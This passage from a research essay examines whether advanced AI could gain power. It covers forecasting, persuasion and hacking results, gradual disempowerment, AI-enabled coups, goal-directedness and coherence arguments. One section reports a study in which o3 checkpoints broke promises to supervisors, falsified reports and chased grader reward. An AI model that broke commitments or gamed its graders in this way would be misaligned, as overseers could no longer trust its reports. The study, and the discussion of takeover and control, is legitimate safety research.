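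A different competition avoids the first problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks ten professional forecasters and many AI bots the same questions over the same period, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots, which it picks by their performance on other questions. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

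| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots made almost no progress for a year, then nearly caught up with the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap between the two teams is far too small to show that either was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

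Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By the time of *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he was working with an AI forecasting company. By then, a bot led that summer's Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places.

Newer models have generally forecast better than older ones, but not always. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions, and the best used GPT-5.1 rather than the newer GPT-5.2, though the difference could be chance. Bots from outside developers took all of the top ten places overall. These bots often do much more research before answering. The winner, for example, ran several searches at once and combined the results of repeated attempts.

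Most of these questions are only about what will happen. An agent choosing between plans needs to predict what would happen if it took a particular action, and AI seems to be worse at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

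AI forecasters also share some human blind spots. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

### Raising and making money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked either to one of the fundraisers or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

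The AI raised about 21p more per person than an unrelated chat did, and the fundraisers raised about 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

That is a large advantage over professionals, though with very small sums. It is also little evidence of how AI would do in negotiation, where the other side has its own interests to protect and can make counter-offers or walk away. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators and salespeople might do better against AI than their canvassers did.

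An AI that forecasts well might instead make money by betting. Suppose a contract costs 40p and pays £1 if a party wins an election. Before fees, a buyer makes 5p on average if the party's real chance of winning is 45%, but nothing if it is 40%. To make a profit, a trader therefore has to know something that the price doesn't already reflect, so matching the best human forecasters is not enough.

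In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten prediction market prices. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none had clearly beaten the price they saw, and at least 442 did worse than they would have by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

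This doesn't rule out trading profits. Dominus checked 527 forecasters, which required a strict standard to screen out lucky results, and that standard could have missed a small but real advantage. A trader can also ignore most questions and bet only when a price looks badly wrong. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that founders of AI forecasting companies say their systems have made money, but these founders have a product to sell.

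AI can also earn money by working, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that it can now do a good deal of freelance work to a professional standard. But none of this makes the AI itself rich, since the donations went to Save the Children and a trading system's profits go to its owner.

### Computer security

Hacking may be the most direct way to turn cognitive ability into power. Persuasion and trading both require another person to agree, but a hacker can gain control of a computer without anyone's consent.

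In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it set up an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested AI systems' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supports the claim that the model was a step forward. The institute found continued improvement on short exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

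In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws in practice. The number of flaws found is hard to interpret, because a well-funded search will find more than a cheap one even if the model is no better.

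Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is some evidence that high scores don't quickly lead to damage. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because their developers try to block misuse and an AI agent seeking power might not attack in a way that anyone would notice.

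The advantage of more capable models is clearest in security. But the institute's simulated networks had no security staff defending them, and its scoring did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Was the prediction right?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far, but only narrowly. Bots now match trained people but have not clearly passed them. One explanation, which Narayanan and Kapoor gave, is that skilled people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Neither Cassi nor the superforecasters beat market prices, which fits that explanation. Another is that AI has only just caught up and will soon pull ahead. The bot team gained 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and there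 has been only one full season since, which is too little to show whether the bots have stopped improving or only paused. A clear win for the bots over the next few seasons would refute the prediction.

Nobody has yet tested exactly what they predicted about persuasion. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. They had also said in advance that giving a bonus to charity was a poor test of acting against self-interest, because people often donate voluntarily. If an AI talked people into handing over their savings or passwords far more often than a trained con artist did, that would be better evidence against their prediction.

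Their reason for the prediction has held up less well. If people were already about as persuasive as anyone could be, AI should not have beaten world-champion debaters by several points. They also argued that human slowness rarely matters outside tasks like chess, but AI's lead seems to have come from its speed and volume. They did acknowledge that it was unclear how much to allow for people's limited patience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists both predictions among those that events have refuted or soon will. That goes too far for the predictions as worded, but it is a fair criticism of the idea that human persuaders had little room for improvement.

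### Access, time and opponents

Each of these tests gave the AI something it would otherwise have had to obtain itself. The persuasion experiments supplied participants who had agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing planning law with a stranger, and platforms can require users to prove who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. A campaign half as persuasive as its rival that reaches ten times as many people will change five times as many minds.

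AI companies already have that kind of reach, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Regular conversations might also make up for the way the effects fade, though no one has tested this over months. Warning people may not help much, since studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

The tests were also short. A persuader had one conversation to change one opinion, and a forecaster's mistake on one question didn't affect the next. An attempt to gain lasting power would probably take months of steps that depend on each other, so early mistakes would make later steps harder.

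Most importantly, hardly anyone was trying to stop the AI. Nobody interrupted its conversations to argue the other side, as a rival would in an election campaign, and nobody changes an election result just to prove a forecaster wrong. Real opponents can change passwords, warn one another and use their own AI. The coached debaters had a chance to adapt, which barely helped them, but they still had to compete by typing and could not check the AI's claims with their own AI or end the conversation.

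## Power that rests on authority, trust and ownership

Outside a test, an AI would have to get money, computers and people's attention from somebody, as people mostly do. A general commands an army because soldiers obey, and a landlord collects rent because courts will evict a tenant who doesn't pay. If most power depends on other people in this way, an AI could be far more intelligent than anyone and still have very little power.

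### Patel's case

Patel's essay of May 2026 grew out of a conversation in which Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same standard, Stalin would be the most intelligent person in history. Patel thinks such people are clever and competent, but says nobody imagines superintelligence as a more extreme version of Trump.

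If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. This is a guess, and the earlier arithmetic on ability and influence implies that a shortage of physicists in government is weak evidence for it.

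Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. In Patel's view, games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning.

The essay also distinguishes AI that is brilliant at science and technology from AI that seeks power. Companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on specific valuable tasks, such as coding, and Patel doesn't think this makes them much more powerful. But he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Companies would surely pay for AI that could negotiate, manage staff and win over customers. Even coding can bring some power, because it helps with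 hacking.

Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, which differs from a single AI outthinking the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Automated firms aren't obviously safer than a single AI, because a successful firm already has customers, contracts and a bank account. An AI that ran one would start with much of the authority that Patel says intelligence can't supply.

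Patel's examples show only that other traits matter as well as intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 70 would have very little chance of becoming president, however charismatic they were.

A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that leaders depend on other people partly because nobody has every skill a large project needs. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and they might all work towards the same goals. Such a group would need far less human help than a president does. It would still need some, because the copies would run on chips in buildings owned by people who could cut off the electricity.

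An AI might also win authority by persuasion. AI systems already persuade people better than champion debaters do in short conversations about policy. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems have no property, votes or pay, but speak so movingly that people might willingly hand them power. The systems present themselves as a suffering, oppressed minority. The main obstacle is that everyone knows they want power for pointless ends.

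Money can also buy authority. Someone with enough of it can hire lawyers, lobbyists and security guards, who may never meet the person paying them. An AI with money could do the same, so how much power AI gains depends partly on who keeps the money it earns.

### Who keeps the earnings

At present an AI's earnings go to its owner. Grace argues that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and treat them as a citizen, and that people may choose not to give AI systems these advantages. AI also has a disadvantage when it competes for jobs, because an employer who can't tell what a system's goals are takes a risk by using it, even if those goals are harmless.

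Grace uses two imaginary people, Charlotte and David, to separate two claims about how power grows. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, her share of control will tend to increase. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will increase even if David starts with more. The argument about AI depends on the second claim. Grace doubts both.

Compound growth shows how much the second idea requires. Suppose that an AI controls a share s of the world's wealth. Its holdings grow at a yearly rate g and everyone else's grow at h, both compounded continuously. The number of years until it controls half is:

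t = ln[(1 − s) / s] / (g − h)

If an AI starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and earns 20% a year, compounded continuously, while everyone else earns 3%, it will own half the world's wealth in about 81 years. If it earns 100% a year, it will take about 14. But if its owners take 85% of its earnings, its 20% growth falls to 3% and its share never rises. Rules about who keeps the earnings could therefore limit an AI's wealth even if it invests brilliantly.

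The formula leaves out theft and gifts. It also assumes that an AI needs its own wealth, although controlling other people's wealth might be enough. Pension fund managers control enormous sums that belong to other people, and an AI could have the same kind of power if people gave it that job.

### Institutions that decide how much control AI gets

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of AI into two steps: greater capability gives AI more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a very powerful AI would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by limiting what even a highly capable system can do.

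They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. A company can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of work. They don't suggest that a person should approve every action, because that would waste most of the benefit of automation. The person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

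Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will do most of the work of controlling AI out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Their main real-world example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

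Cars are a favourable example, though, because a crash is easy to notice and investigators can usually work out which car caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act. If people lost influence to AI gradually, the harm would be more like that of social media. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to give up control may be greatest.

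Even the future that Narayanan and Kapoor call normal might involve giving AI a lot of authority. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions from an executive like Tim Cook. People moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and the post raises the question of what work will be left for them once machines replace mental labor too.

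### How people might hand over control

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out how people could lose control without a takeover. In this scenario, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, or just faster or cheaper, so people let it make most of the decisions where competence matters, as they may soon do with driving. Once AI makes most decisions, people no longer control the future. AI could also use manipulation to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give it, but the other steps in the argument don't depend on this.

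AI Impacts includes the objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at many things, and they haven't lost power to it. For example, a driver who follows a satnav's directions still chooses the destination.

This objection works for the satnav because the driver would notice arriving in the wrong town and can switch the satnav off without losing much. With advanced AI, people might not be able to tell whether it did its job, or to switch it off without losing a lot.

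The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2023 analogy, which AI Impacts quotes, shows how people could lose the first protection. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references don't help much, because a dishonest applicant who is clever enough will do well in all of them. Cotra was describing people who train AI systems much smarter than themselves, but a society that relied on AI for most of its decisions would have the same problem. It might be worse off than the child, who will eventually grow up and be able to check the accounts.

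Competition could remove the second protection. If a company's rivals all use AI managers that are better and cheaper than human ones, the company can't switch off its own without losing business. This is the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that even incremental improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking", create a substantial risk that people will eventually lose their influence (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including companionship.

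Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they think this would happen in three areas:

- **The economy.** AI replaces workers, and then people lose their part in economic decisions as well.
- **Culture.** AI produces a flood of new material, which changes how culture develops and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses.
- **The state.** AI runs an effective bureaucracy that gives citizens no real way to take part in governing.

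In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud doubted that people could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He argued that employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, because unreliable workers are more trouble than they are worth. He expects adults to end up in a similar position, and thinks it will come to seem irresponsible to involve a person in any important decision.

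Duvenaud makes a similar argument about the state. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, he thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them. If AI could do everything people do at lower cost, citizens would become an expense, and activism would be their only remaining influence. Governments that restricted their citizens' freedoms might then gain an advantage over those that didn't.

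AI could also remove a check on individual rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person would make those people unnecessary. The ruler would then gain the power those people had, and the AI would only be following orders.

### Would people let it happen?

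Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe through changes that reinforce each other, without any serious opposition. Real societies notice what is happening and react, sometimes in advance. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound to begin with. Similarly, people who expected to lose control to AI might organise against it well before they had lost much.

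Nuclear power is a good precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it provoked a backlash in many countries, which is generally thought to have held it back severely. But its opponents had an advantage that opponents of AI might lack, because countries could burn coal instead. A country that gave up AI might fall behind its rivals in every industry at once.

Workers can win a strike because their employer loses money while they are out, but the employer loses nothing if AI can do their jobs. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed while companies and governments still need people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

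Ownership may protect people for longer than work does. Shareholders already live off companies they don't run and couldn't run. If ordinary people owned enough of the automated economy, they could do well without anyone needing their labour. But most people own very little of it, and property rights protect owners only as long as the government enforces them. If Duvenaud is right about what governments would do once they no longer needed their citizens, shares might not be much protection either.

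In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a substance that will dissolve human institutions. Farrell and Shalizi don't expect it to produce a bureaucracy without people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the opposite criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that gradual early effects don't show that a technology will go on behaving like earlier ones.

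### How much authority AI has now

Usage figures are weak evidence of how much authority AI has. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and hours are the wrong measure because a system that turns down a mortgage in a second has more authority than one that drafts emails all day.

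Authority also doesn't always go to the most intelligent systems. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as judging who is likely to commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A formula that helps decide whether a defendant gets bail has more power over that person than a far more intelligent chatbot does, which fits Patel's view of where power comes from.

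Newer systems have a role in important decisions too. The US military's National Defense University reports that JPMorgan Chase uses AI to detect fraud and assess credit risk across millions of accounts, and that the US National Weather Service uses it to produce earlier storm forecasts. These uses give AI different amounts of authority. Officials who receive a forecast still have to decide whether to evacuate a town, but a credit assessment may largely settle whether someone gets a loan.

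In software development, AI does a much larger share of the work than of the decision-making. At Google DeepMind, for example, people were still involved in most code changes in October 2026.

In the armed forces, people still have formal authority, but how much they actually decide is less clear. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI moves targeting and some elements of judgment deeper into military systems without replacing human decisions outright. A 2026 article in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that the US military makes unrealistic assumptions about how people will think and behave when working with advanced AI.

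One way to check how much authority supervisors have over an AI in practice would be to compare how often it is wrong with how often they overrule it. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of cases and they overrule it in 0.5%. Even if they are right every time they overrule it, nine-tenths of its mistakes would get through, and they would have very little practical authority despite having full formal authority.

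The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will stay in charge while AI does more of the work. It supports the prediction only weakly, because the early stages of gradual disempowerment would look much the same. A better test will come when companies and governments have relied on AI for so long that it would be hard for them to take decisions back from it.

### A different route to the same outcome

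Like the original argument, gradual disempowerment ends with people permanently losing control, but it requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with goals of its own. AI that was slightly better and much cheaper than people at most jobs might be enough.

| Route | Who gains power | Does AI need goals of its own? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an AI agent | The AI | Yes | Intelligence can overcome people's head start |
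| AI-enabled coup | A small group of people | No | AI can replace the people a ruler depends on |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that AI runs | No | Competition punishes anyone who keeps people in charge |

As a complete argument, then, gradual disempowerment replaces the original. Proof that most goals give an AI no reason to seek power would not affect it. Governments might prevent gradual disempowerment by agreeing to keep people in charge of important decisions, even if nobody learned how to give an AI the right goals.

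But the handover of authority also helps the original argument at its weakest point. Patel objects that being clever doesn't make anyone obey you. If companies and governments put AI in charge for ordinary commercial and military reasons, an AI with goals of its own could have authority without having to win it. Anyone making the original argument would still need to show that such an AI would exist and that its goals would conflict with people's. They would also have to give up the claim that intelligence brings power by itself, because in this version AI becomes powerful only if people keep deciding to rely on it.

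## Will advanced AI be an agent with goals of its own?

A company could put an AI in charge of its warehouses without giving it any lasting goal. If the AI ordered stock, scheduled lorries and stopped when the work was done, any harm it caused would come from its mistakes or from the people who gave it instructions. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI that keeps pursuing a goal when nobody has asked it to, or when people want it to stop.

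### Degrees of goal-directedness

People use "goal-directed" for at least three kinds of behaviour. A coding assistant carries out an assigned task, such as fixing a bug, and then stops. An ambitious politician pursues the same goal for decades, in one situation after another, without anyone assigning it. An expected utility maximiser goes further still. It has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility:

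EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

Here a is an action, U(o) is the number the utility function gives to outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose a maximiser can choose either a certain outcome worth 9 or a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing. It will always take the gamble, because 0.1 × 100 is 10, which is more than 9.

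No real system can calculate the best option for every choice, because that would take far too much computing power. Grace uses the word "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being true maximisers, and thinks people are pseudo-agents at best.

Pseudo-agents vary enormously in how widely they search for ways to achieve a goal. Grace starts with a thermostat that keeps a room at 68°F (20°C). A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. At the far end is a system that takes any well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68°F, including renovating the house, paying for research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks people may not be very far along this range, but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

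The argument for catastrophe depends on systems that are much more goal-directed than a thermostat, and Grace isn't convinced that anyone will need to build them. Grace imagines an economy full of AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable or help the Democrats win an election. These systems plan and forecast, but they don't build nanotechnology to control people's brains, because their designers made them behave like someone running a shop or a campaign.

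This is easier to believe of tasks that people already know how to do than of tasks that nobody has managed. A system can drive a car by following familiar patterns, but one that reliably cured diseases that are now incurable would have to find methods nobody had used before. It would need to search widely for ways to achieve its goal, though it might still stop when the work was done.

### Why companies build agents

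In the 2010s, people who worried about AI risk debated whether developers could avoid it by building tools, which answer questions or recommend actions and leave a person to act. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that agents would outcompete tools commercially because they don't have to wait for a person, and would learn better because they could choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expected a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, that together could do whatever a superintelligent agent could.

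Branwen was right about the market. As of late 2026, agents are ordinary commercial products that software companies use routinely. Developers also spend heavily on training them. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that developers now train models to act in about a million practice environments, and that on balance this stage uses more computing power than the initial training on text. For example, the developers of one model, Beam, ran the initial training on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well. The second stage took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as the first.

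Developers want agents that can work alone for longer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028.

Drexler was partly right, though, because customers mostly pay for agents that do a limited job and then stop. Grace points out other incentives against stronger goal-directedness. Few people can say exactly what they want, so a system that pursued their instructions too hard would keep producing expensive surprises. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who look for unexpected ways to help the company. Grace concludes that the most profitable degree of goal-directedness is probably well short of the maximum, but still higher than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people.

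Commercial demand is therefore good evidence for agents that carry out assigned tasks, but much weaker evidence for agents with goals of their own. The difference between these two kinds of agent may shrink as tasks get longer. An agent running a six-month research project must keep the same aim as circumstances change, deal with obstacles its employer never mentioned, and set itself many smaller goals. An employer would want all of that, but would also want the agent to give up the project when told to.

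Some researchers still hope to avoid agents altogether. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world without acting to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Each part would also estimate the uncertainty in its output. Scientists could use the system for research, and companies could use it to block any action by their AI agents that it rated too likely to cause harm.

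If Scientist AI worked, people could have much of the benefit of superintelligence without creating a superintelligent agent. But someone would still have to act on its answers, and a person who carried out its plans might do as much damage as an agent. The proposal also wouldn't stop others from building agents. The argument for catastrophe requires only some advanced systems to be agents, so Scientist AI would help most if it could keep other companies' agents under control.

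### What training rewards

Even if no company wants an AI with its own goals, training might produce one by accident. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts. A model could score well because it does what its developers intended, because it has learned a separate habit for each kind of task, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, all three look the same.

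*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers. The study used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The training run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other's reversed these preferences. Training the models on the false information, instead of including it in their instructions, made them less likely to disbelieve it or recognise a test.

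Each copy was then made to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

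The late checkpoint broke its promise far more often in the first condition than in the second. A model that did what OpenAI's leadership wanted would have done the opposite. In one example, the checkpoint made the promise and broke it after writing in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure and that the unit tests would decide the grade.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the big change was the fall to 9%. A belief about the grader was enough to make a mostly dishonest model mostly honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result.

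Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices among the other three changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. Two of the four main sets of tasks showed a clear rise, but the other two gave mixed results.

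The researchers also checked the method by training three versions of an open model, each to please a different authority, and trying to identify which was which. They correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. The version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had not fully worked.

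The late checkpoint chose different actions depending on what it expected the grader to reward, which looks like more than a collection of habits. By the definition used here, it was behaving as an agent. But a model whose goal is a good score on today's task might have no goals for tomorrow. Or it might seek approval only as a means, for example to stop its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a model that seeks approval only as a means has no reason to behave well once its graders can't affect its other goals.

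The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after similar reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo may have had less training than o3, or less varied training, but one failed replication can't show which difference mattered.

Researchers are now trying to predict when such a trait will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team hopes the measurements will give researchers a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

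The basic idea is similar to natural selection. In the simplest case, each round of training changes the odds that a model will use a given way of thinking:

new odds = old odds × (success rate with it ÷ success rate without it)

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The odds that it thinks about its grader then grow by a factor of 1.2 with each round of training. After 26 rounds, it does so in more than half of its attempts, even though nobody intended to teach it to.

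But success rates also change during training. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that accounts for this, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the habit of thinking about how to earn reward and acting on it, more likely to emerge. With only one environment, a model may quickly learn a trick that works just as well there as thinking about the grader, so reward-seeking loses its advantage. With a thousand environments, it might need a thousand tricks, while practice at working out what one grader rewards could help with all the others. Lambert's figure of a million environments suggests that developers now train their models in the way that would most favour reward-seeking.

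The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over to new environments at least as well as narrower skills do. A commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore mostly improve general skills without creating a new goal. It would produce reward-seeking only if a model could still score higher by thinking about its grader than by being good at the task. That is most likely when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two models that outside researchers had trained to exploit such mistakes were more sensitive to beliefs about their graders than the unmodified versions were.

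A model also has to recognize that something is scoring it. OpenAI reports that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, so future models will probably meet this condition more easily.

### Coherence

Another argument is that intelligent systems will tend to become maximisers however their developers train them, because anything else wastes resources. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a standard statement of it. The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but which leaves it worse off overall.

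Imagine an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a pear and £100. A trader offers it a banana for the pear and £1, then an apple for the banana and £1, then a pear for the apple and £1. After accepting all three offers, the agent has a pear again, but only £97. After 33 such cycles, it has a pear and £1.

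An expected utility maximiser can't be exploited through circular preferences, because it assigns each option a number and prefers the option with the higher one. If an apple has a higher number than a banana, and a banana has a higher number than a pear, then a pear can't have a higher number than an apple.

The example shows that circular preferences can be expensive. People often claim that mathematical results called coherence theorems prove something much broader, that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than some available alternative. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. The cited theorems either prove something else or assume much of what they are supposed to prove.

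One common assumption is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values both exactly the same. An agent violates this if it has no preference between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday, and still has none when the beach holiday becomes £50 more expensive. If it valued the two holidays equally, the extra £50 would make it prefer the mountain holiday. Because it neither prefers one nor values them equally, no set of numbers can describe its preferences.

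This agent can protect itself from exploitation, without becoming a maximiser, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Otherwise, it could swap the cheap beach holiday for the mountain holiday, then swap the mountain holiday for the expensive beach holiday, and end up £50 worse off. The rule makes it refuse the second swap because it has already given up the cheap beach holiday.

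Defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They are right that some theorems show that agents that avoid particular kinds of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in particular ways, but this doesn't settle whether those theorems apply to the AI systems people will build.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument fails. Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that would let us predict an AI's behaviour in this way: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

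Thornley disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. The other two claims are also doubtful. An AI with circular preferences might never meet a trader who knew about them, and would then lose nothing by keeping them. And knowing that an AI is a maximiser tells us very little about what it will do. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else.

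johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, avoids the problem of the twitching robot by considering only values that depend on the state of the world at some final time. An agent's behaviour can then be inconsistent with every such set of values, so calling it coherent says something. But this assumes an agent that already cares how the world ends up, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

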